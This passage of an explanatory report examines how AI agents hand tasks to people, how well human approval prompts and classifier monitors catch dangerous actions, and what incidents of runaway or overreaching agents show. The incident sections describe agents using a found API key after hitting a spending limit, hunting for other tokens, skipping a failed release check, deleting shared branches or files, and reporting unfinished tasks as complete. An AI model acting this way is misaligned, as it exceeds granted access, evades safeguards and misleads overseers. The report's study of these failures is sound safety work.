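| Finish every answer, then hand over the least certain | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The rule handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Stopping bad answers early saved about as many tokens as the larger model used. Handing over early used about 30% fewer tokens than waiting for the answer to finish. But this figure counts tokens from both models equally and leaves out the text the larger model has to read. Since the larger model costs more per token, the percentage of money saved would probably be smaller.

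The estimate would have been more reliable if taken later, since its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Handing over earlier saves more work but means acting on a less reliable estimate.

The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks, but only 56% of those the small model got wrong. Basing a threshold on the 80.9% figure would overstate the value of handing over, because the tasks that need help are harder than average. The test covered only one pair of models, which wrote single answers without tools. An agent can't take back an e-mail the way a model can discard half a program, so a handover is worth most before an irreversible step, as Lin and colleagues note.

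### What a handover message should contain

The person or model that takes over needs enough information to decide without redoing the work. Besides the goal, the history and the saved state, Roitman recommends labelling the agent's proposal as a suggestion. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, requires the reason for the request, its context and the exact input needed. For the invoice agent's refund e-mail, the message could look like this:

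```
REASON (written by the software)
  Stated confidence is 60%. The threshold is 80%.
QUESTION
  Did the $4,810 transfer pay for anything besides the $4,180 invoice?
EVIDENCE
  Invoice, bank record, earlier invoices from this supplier (attached)
DONE SO FAR
  Four invoices matched. No e-mail sent about this one.
AGENT'S SUGGESTION, NOT A DECISION
  Ask the supplier to refund $630.
NOT ALLOWED UNTIL SOMEONE ANSWERS
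  E-mailing the supplier or closing this invoice
IF NOBODY ANSWERS BY FRIDAY AT 5 P.M.
  The invoice stays open and the finance manager gets this request.
```

The question asks for the fact that the bookkeeper has and the agent lacks, whereas "May I send this e-mail?" would invite a quick yes. The software gives the reason first, because the model may describe its own action too favourably. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around agents, recommends this order. It also describes giving each request its own number, so that an answer can't approve a request the person never saw.

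The list of forbidden actions matters most when another agent takes over. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how firm rules weaken as one agent summarises a task for the next. The receiving agent can't see the full policy, so "wait for approval" may reach it as a note of caution. The full record in that experiment states who can resolve the problem, what remains forbidden and which fallback is allowed. A second model can't read the first one's internal state either, so Shaikh's handover passes on text containing the partial reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and any evidence found.

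### When nobody answers

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares three ways to handle an unanswered request. The software can refuse the action after a set time, which keeps the run moving but makes the decision for the person. It can also wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder, but either may stall the run. The guide recommends never answering automatically while the software is running.

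Other designs allow a default. In *Right to History* (2026), an action that waits too long counts as rejected. *AutoSwarm* (2026) keeps the question open and passes it to the responsible agent's superior, without treating a missing result as accepted. None of these designs treats silence as approval, which would be the worst choice for a payment or deletion.

Refusing can also do harm. If a correct payment is due on Friday, leaving it unpaid may cost the company a late fee. The company should therefore choose a default for each type of action in advance, and send urgent requests to a second person well before the deadline. The log should also record whether a person declined to decide or never replied. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) requires this distinction because a request someone declined to decide needs a person with more authority, while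 an unanswered one may need only a reminder.

In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the pending action and lets the agent work on other tasks until the answer arrives. The invoice agent could meanwhile match the remaining invoices, as long as none depends on the disputed transfer.

A late approval may also rest on outdated facts. If the bookkeeper approves the refund e-mail on Monday, the supplier may already have returned the money. *Right to History* therefore checks the agent's permissions again after an approval, and the invoice agent should search the bank record again. If someone has stopped the run in the meantime, the software should reject the approval.

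A company can test these arrangements by staging handovers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking whether the agent handed over in the right cases, how long a person took to acknowledge the handover and to gain real control, what information that person received, and what the agent did during the delay.

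## Human review in a blind experiment and in use

A handover helps only if the person receiving it examines it before answering. This is difficult with permission prompts, because a coding agent may show a developer dozens or hundreds of them a day, nearly all for harmless commands. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command under these conditions.

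### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks permission before editing files or running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

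The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
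|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check behind the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

They also did worse as sessions went on. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

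Such a low rate changes when a review is worth its price. The threshold formula for a perfect reviewer assumes that every wrong proposal gets caught. If the reviewer approves every correct proposal but catches only a share d of the wrong ones, a review pays when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{d\,c_w}$$

where p is the agent's chance of being right, c_l the price of a review and c_w the cost of a mistake. With a $5 review and a $100 mistake, the threshold is 0.95 for a perfect reviewer, 0.63 for one who catches 13.6% of the mistakes, and zero for one who catches 5%. A habitual click costs far less than $5, of course. At ten cents it may well be worth its price, and it still lets 86% of the mistakes through.

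### How far the experiment can be trusted

The 95% interval for the testers' rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the result. The blinding was necessary because testers who expected a trap would have looked for one.

The setting is a bigger concern because the testers weren't working on their own projects. A deleted folder would not have affected them, and some may have just wanted to finish a paid session. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

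The decline during sessions also has more than one possible explanation. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Choosing the position of the dangerous prompt at random would have prevented this, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so. It also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only ten, the classifier's 89% would be based on ten problems rather than 1,053.

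The experiment also lacks a count of false alarms, the safe commands a reviewer refuses. A reviewer who refuses everything stops every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without that count. Anthropic measured false alarms for the classifier, but on other data.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. The experiment tested its own classifier, and it published the findings in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on several paid plans a week later. The programmer Simon Willison responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

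The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a classifier does better than people who click through prompts. It doesn't compare the classifier with a person who reads each command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Older findings on attention and automation

Permission prompts expose reviewers to two problems that psychologists have long studied. The first is that vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals, declines with time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The second is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of checking it.

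Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, and some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments were correct and contradicted it.

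The testers in Anthropic's experiment faced both conditions at once. Dangerous commands were rare, and they were proposed by an agent that is usually right. The result can't show how much each condition contributed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites further research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time and monitored automation less closely when they were busy with something else, as developers often are when a prompt appears.

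### When there is more to find

People catch far more when reviewing is their main task and they often need to refuse actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

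The independently funded experiment compared three ways of giving permission:

| | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The first group's 59.6% is more than four times the testers' rate, but the tasks were very different. Seven of 18 prompts should have been refused, and every prompt described the action in plain words rather than as a command. The excessive actions were also mild. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport, many perhaps because they liked the idea.

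In the second group, the model passed all seven excessive actions and only three necessary ones to the participants, who still approved 46% of the excessive actions. So removing routine prompts did not make people stricter, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. It might help more in a long working day, when fatigue has time to build up.

The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. A company that wants its agent never to pay a new supplier should choose "never", since "ask" leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt.

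The content of an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents' file operations, attributes 31 of the reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. It gives the example of a request to run a routine-looking installation script, where approval covers whatever code the script contains. A reviewer would have to open the script to judge such a request properly.

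### What people approve in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so the rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The experiment makes habit more plausible, because people caught few of the prompts that they should have refused.

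Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do before work starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. People probably reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps. Nobody has tested that by hiding a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users notice it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 agent systems and found that most request approval for single commands or calls, while a few, such as the coding agent Devin, request it for whole plans.

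Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks skipped.

Developers report the same habits. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, from reaching the internet to running destructive commands. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was nearly the same, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

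Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. Those who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

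The survey relies on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and its sample isn't representative. The researchers kept 203 of 583 responses after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. The survey is better evidence of links between habits than of how common each habit is.

### From approving to interrupting

Experience changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn here is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop, so it may contain many steps.)

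Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching for trouble. The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. People who dislike working with an agent may give up before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group partly self-selected. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

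Interrupting also works better against harms that unfold over several steps. It can stop a loop that is wasting money or an agent that has begun to rewrite the wrong file, but it usually comes too late to stop a payment that takes one step.

Among tool calls by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% of all actions seemed irreversible. A model made these classifications and sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the involvement figures are upper limits.

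A survey from the previous year gave similar evidence. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues questioned 306 people who build or run agents and found that 68% of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Such short runs are much easier to supervise than the invoice agent's forty steps. The survey predates current models, though, and companies may now allow longer runs.

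### Questions on harder tasks

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the model may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Another, simpler explanation is that harder tasks usually take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to ask a question. If it had a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, however hard the step was, it would ask in about 2% of four-step turns and about 10% of 20-step turns. The rate per turn would rise fivefold even if the agent could not recognize difficulty. Showing that the agent asks at the right moments requires knowing which facts were missing, as in the tests with deliberately incomplete instructions.

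Anthropic also found that Claude stops itself to ask more often than people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses logs from real users, found the reverse. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two findings may differ because of which users shared their logs or how each team defined a question. In the same logs, users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, so they corrected it far more often than they interrupted it.

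### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's announcement also compares harm in real sessions that the company's safety software flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

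This comparison is observational, because users chose the mode themselves. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on important systems, where the same mistake does more damage.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Without the real flagging rates, it is impossible to tell which mode causes more harm per session.

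### A classifier in place of the prompt

Auto mode became available in March 2026, months before the blind experiment. Anthropic built it in response to approval fatigue, after finding that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

Read-only actions and some other routine ones go ahead immediately. The classifier reviews the rest in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. Unlike a confidence threshold, this check doesn't use the agent's assessment of its own work.

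When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason in place of a result and looks for a safer way to continue. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
if classifier.allows(action, user_messages, tool_calls):
    in_a_row = 0
    result = run(action)
else:
    in_a_row, total = in_a_row + 1, total + 1
    result = classifier.reason            # goes back to the agent
    if in_a_row == 3 or total == 20:
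        if person_present:
            return_to_manual_approval()
        else:
            end_run()
```

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system calls in a person, or ends the run if the agent is unattended. This limit works like no-progress detection, but it counts refused actions instead of repeated ones. Without it, an agent could keep pursuing the same outcome, and each attempt would give the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

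Ordinary work should rarely reach the limit. Anthropic's March tests give the following error rates, with the safe actions taken from its employees' normal use and the overreaching ones from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Overreaching actions missed (52 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
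| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 0.4% of safe actions are mistakenly refused, a run would reach twenty mistaken refusals after about 5,000 safe actions. With the first stage alone, it would reach twenty after about 235. Adding the second stage therefore makes unattended work practical, but it also lets more overreaching actions through.

With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier's 11% miss rate in the August experiment isn't evidence of improvement, because the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, while the 52 actions were mostly honest attempts to help that went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

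In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar system for the code editor Cursor. Its classifier can read files before allowing or blocking an action, and it returns an explanation to the agent. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations interrupt the user at least once.

In Claude Code, some decisions still go to a person. Users can write rules that always trigger a prompt for certain tools. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that these rules and a built-in check on deleting critical folders apply in every mode.

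### Limits that nobody wrote down

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues reported an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks that were vague about which objects it could change. The classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Some unsafe actions never reached the classifier, and when these are included, 81% of unsafe actions went ahead. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the tasks to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

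In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace most of these errors to rules the agent had not seen. They ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents and collected 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. If a user asks an agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague, for example, neither the agent nor the classifier can know that those are off limits.

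The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated what the agent could change, and had each product's classifier judge the same actions again:

| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

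Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Stronger models did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the software counts that as a block. For the same reason, it blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, where the usual model blocked 23.

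The sentence stating the limits had an even larger effect on the agents. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. However, the researchers derived the sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will forget some limits.

The classifiers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions when the agent first proposed them. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, it missed 10 and then 16. A single approval of a borderline action is therefore weak evidence that the action is safe.

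Here a human reviewer may have an advantage that the blind experiment didn't measure, because the person who made a request usually knows which files belong to a colleague. The experiment's commands were clearly dangerous, so recognising them took attention but no private knowledge. Such knowledge helps only if the person is still paying attention when the prompt appears, and writing it into the request beforehand is more reliable.

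### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action of an agent, but the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

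An agent that only matches a company's own invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk category. If the company used a similar agent to decide on loans to individuals, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would also apply. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Someone who approves every case out of habit would probably not meet that standard.

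A company can test how well its reviewers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting harmless but wrong proposals among the real ones and having software block them before they take effect. The invoice company could plant a false match every week. If the bookkeeper catches 12 of 20, the catch rate is about 60%, although with so few tests it could be from 36% to 81%. With a 60% catch rate, and at $5 for a review and $100 for a mistake, the threshold for asking the bookkeeper falls from 0.95 to about 0.92.

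## Incident reports of runaway agents

A search of source code like the one Hou and colleagues did can find loops without limits, but not the damage they cause. Evidence of that damage comes from reports of runs that went wrong. One involved an agent that reconciled accounts, as the invoice agent did.

### One corrupted value in a ledger

A global financial-services provider had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to the internal billing databases. The agent came to a corrupted null value (null normally marks an empty field) and called a formatting tool to handle the record. When the tool failed, the agent tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the run disrupted live business transactions. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consultancy, described the incident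 in its September report *AI risk and resilience*, and Churchill (2026) retells it step by step in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

No attacker was involved. The agent had no rule that ended the run after repeated failures or a certain amount of spending. Churchill doesn't say what stopped the run.

Mandiant draws on its own fieldwork but doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the figures. Churchill and Pogorelec (2026, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*) both rely on Mandiant's report, so the three accounts amount to one source.

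### When a limit would have stopped the ledger agent

The figures work out at about four calls a second and $3.33 per call. If the calls came at an even pace, all cost the same and took one step each, different limits would have ended the run at these points:

| Limit | Calls made | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three errors in a row | 3 | Under 1 second | $10 |
| 40 steps | 40 | 10 seconds | $133 |
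| $500 an hour | 150 | 36 seconds | $500 |
| $5,000 an hour | 1,500 | 6 minutes | $5,000 |
| None | 15,000 | Under 1 hour | $50,000 |

The step limit might have worked less well than this, because each step may have started many calls. The agent made about four calls a second, which is very fast for an agent that waits for each reply before it continues. If each call took ten seconds, about 42 would have been running at any moment. At 42 calls per step, a limit of 40 steps would have allowed 1,680 calls and a bill of $5,600. A spending cap works regardless of the number of calls per step, although the 42 calls already running when the agent reached the cap could have added about $140.

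The error limit has the lowest cost in the table, but that figure depends on how the software counts errors. If the agent successfully reread the record after every failed correction, a counter of consecutive errors would have reset to zero each time, whereas a counter of failures per ledger record would have reached three on the fifth call.

Costs may also have risen during the run as the history grew. If the price of each call rose in proportion to its place in the run, total spending after n calls would have been

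$$\$50{,}000 \times \left(\frac{n}{15{,}000}\right)^2$$

A cap of $500 would then have allowed 1,500 calls over six minutes instead of 150 calls over 36 seconds. The company would have lost the same amount, but the agent would have had ten times as many chances to damage the ledger.

An hourly cap also resets every hour. An agent that got stuck at 6 p.m. on a Friday could spend $500 an hour until 8 a.m. on Monday, or $31,000 in all. The company would therefore also need a cap on the whole run.

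Even a tight cap might not have protected the business transactions, because a single bad write could have disrupted them. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. The agent could still waste money in a loop, but it couldn't change the live databases.

### Two weeks with agents on a live server

Incident reports rarely include a full record of the set-up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had more control over the set-up because they ran the agents themselves. They gave six agents e-mail accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access on isolated virtual machines. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents on the chat service Discord for two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the agents.

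Some agents fell into long exchanges with each other, and some started background processes with no end condition. An ordinary step limit may not stop either. When two agents answer each other, each message can start a new run. If every answer takes two steps, neither agent comes near a limit of 25 steps per run, however long the conversation lasts. The software needs a limit on the number of messages in the conversation.

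A background process is a program that keeps running after the command that started it has returned. The agent's software counts the launch as one successful step, and the run may end normally while the program continues to use the machine. The operating system can end such a program after a set time. On Linux, for example, putting `timeout 1h` before a command stops it after an hour.

Scheduled runs cause a similar problem. By default, the agents' software, OpenClaw, wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, which comes to 672 runs in two weeks. A limit of 25 steps per run would still allow 16,800 steps in that time.

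The scheduled tasks often failed to start. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. The study therefore shows that people can lead agents into endless activity, but it is weak evidence that agents often start such activity unprompted. Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

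They also judge that their agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it over. The agents often asked for instructions, but an agent can do that and still fail to ask when it most needs help. In several cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, so a safeguard that relied on the agent's own report would have failed.

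### Spending that the agent's software didn't record

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes splitting a large job of analysing images and videos among ten Codex sessions. When one session used up its subscription allowance, it kept working by writing scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's pay-per-use service, with an access key it found in a settings file in the project folder.

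On July 19, the scripts sent 1,917 requests containing 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. The account charged the user's card automatically three times. Codex's log did not include the requests because they came from separate programs that the agent had started. The user found the requests on the billing page.

The allowance stopped the session's ordinary model calls, but the agent still had a command line and a working key. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have prevented this. A stricter step limit wouldn't have, since one step is enough to start a script that sends thousands of requests. The user had also set a monthly limit of $600 for the whole organisation, but the July bill came to $812.47, 35% over the limit. A company should therefore test its provider's limit before relying on it as a hard cap.

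Anthropic describes a similar case, adapted from its internal incident log. After a login error, an agent searched settings files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In both cases, the agent treated a barrier as a problem to solve.

A step limit can also fail if it resets each time the agent restarts. In *GPT-5.6*, another forum post, a Codex user on Windows counted about 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no results in one session. The user had run larger jobs earlier that month without trouble and suspects, from local log files, that the program got stuck restarting and compacting its history (replacing it with a shorter version). The fault may have been in the ordinary software around the model. If the calls were spread evenly, there were about 325 between restarts, so a 400-step limit that reset at each restart would never have triggered.

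A runaway agent may spend money on more than model calls. In May 2026, an agent tried to join DN42, a hobby network run by volunteers, to scan and index it, as the network operator Lan Tian recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent's owner shut it down after about 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30. If the agent spent at an even rate, a cap of $100 a day would have stopped it after 22 minutes. A token cap might have missed much of the spending, because an AWS bill can include servers and data traffic.

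The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. Kelly, who writes for a vendor of agent controls, notes that outsiders can't verify the original request or the e-mail that reported the bill. That e-mail also asked for donations, so its sender had a reason to exaggerate.

### Damage in one or a few steps

In all these cases, the cost built up over many calls. Anthropic's incident log also contains cases in which an agent did damage in only a few steps. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

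That is about three steps, and an iteration limit low enough to prevent it would also prevent almost all useful work. A permission prompt that listed the branches and showed that they were on the shared server could have helped, but only if the user read it. The testers in Anthropic's blind experiment mostly did not read their prompts.

In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing cluster job whose name seemed the closest match. That job could have belonged to someone else. Software can check who owns a job before allowing the deletion.

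A third agent tried to release a program, and an automatic check failed. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A limit of three attempts would not have stopped it, because the second attempt was already dangerous. The company has to make that option unavailable to the agent.

The log also records attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure or contents, on a live production database. Anthropic attributes such incidents to agents that take more initiative than the user intended. The company doesn't say whether any migrations succeeded, how often such attempts happen, or how confident the agents would have said they were.

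In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing `HOME`, the setting that stores the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen if the change applied to one command but not the next, so that a command meant to remove the temporary folder removed the personal one.

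These deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox (which restricts where programs can write) and without automatic review of its actions. A sandbox that blocked access to the personal folder would have stopped the command regardless of the model's confidence. Once such a command has finished, users can recover the deleted files only from a backup.

### How much an incident report can establish

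*Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. Each entry quotes a maintainer or user, and some give the loss in dollars. The causes include retries that multiply costs and helper agents that each spend the full budget of the agent that started them.

The catalogue's 63 confirmed overruns come from 18 software ecosystems, so the problem isn't limited to one product. Another 47 entries, mostly missing features and requests for budget controls, are kept separate because they don't describe confirmed overruns. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because it leaves out runs that went well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a list of 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, has the same limitation. It was published by Cyera, which sells data-security software.

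The number of published cases also depends on who chooses to report them. Someone who loses $450 may write a forum post, while a bank may prefer to keep a larger loss private. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise failures that their products might prevent.

Successful safeguards leave even less public evidence than runaway agents do. Suppose that agents at 100 companies get stuck in a loop. At 90 of them, a $5 spending cap ends the run and nobody writes about it. The other ten lose $5,000 each, and two publish an account. Readers then learn of two runaway agents and none of the 90 successful caps. Those caps would be recorded only in the companies' own logs, and someone would have to examine the stopped runs to separate the loops from useful work that the cap cut short.

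Estimates of what a missing safeguard would have prevented are also uncertain. The table for the ledger agent assumes the run would have ended at the limit, with no other program restarting it and no other way for the agent to spend money. But the Codex session that wrote its own scripts began its most expensive work after it had reached a limit.
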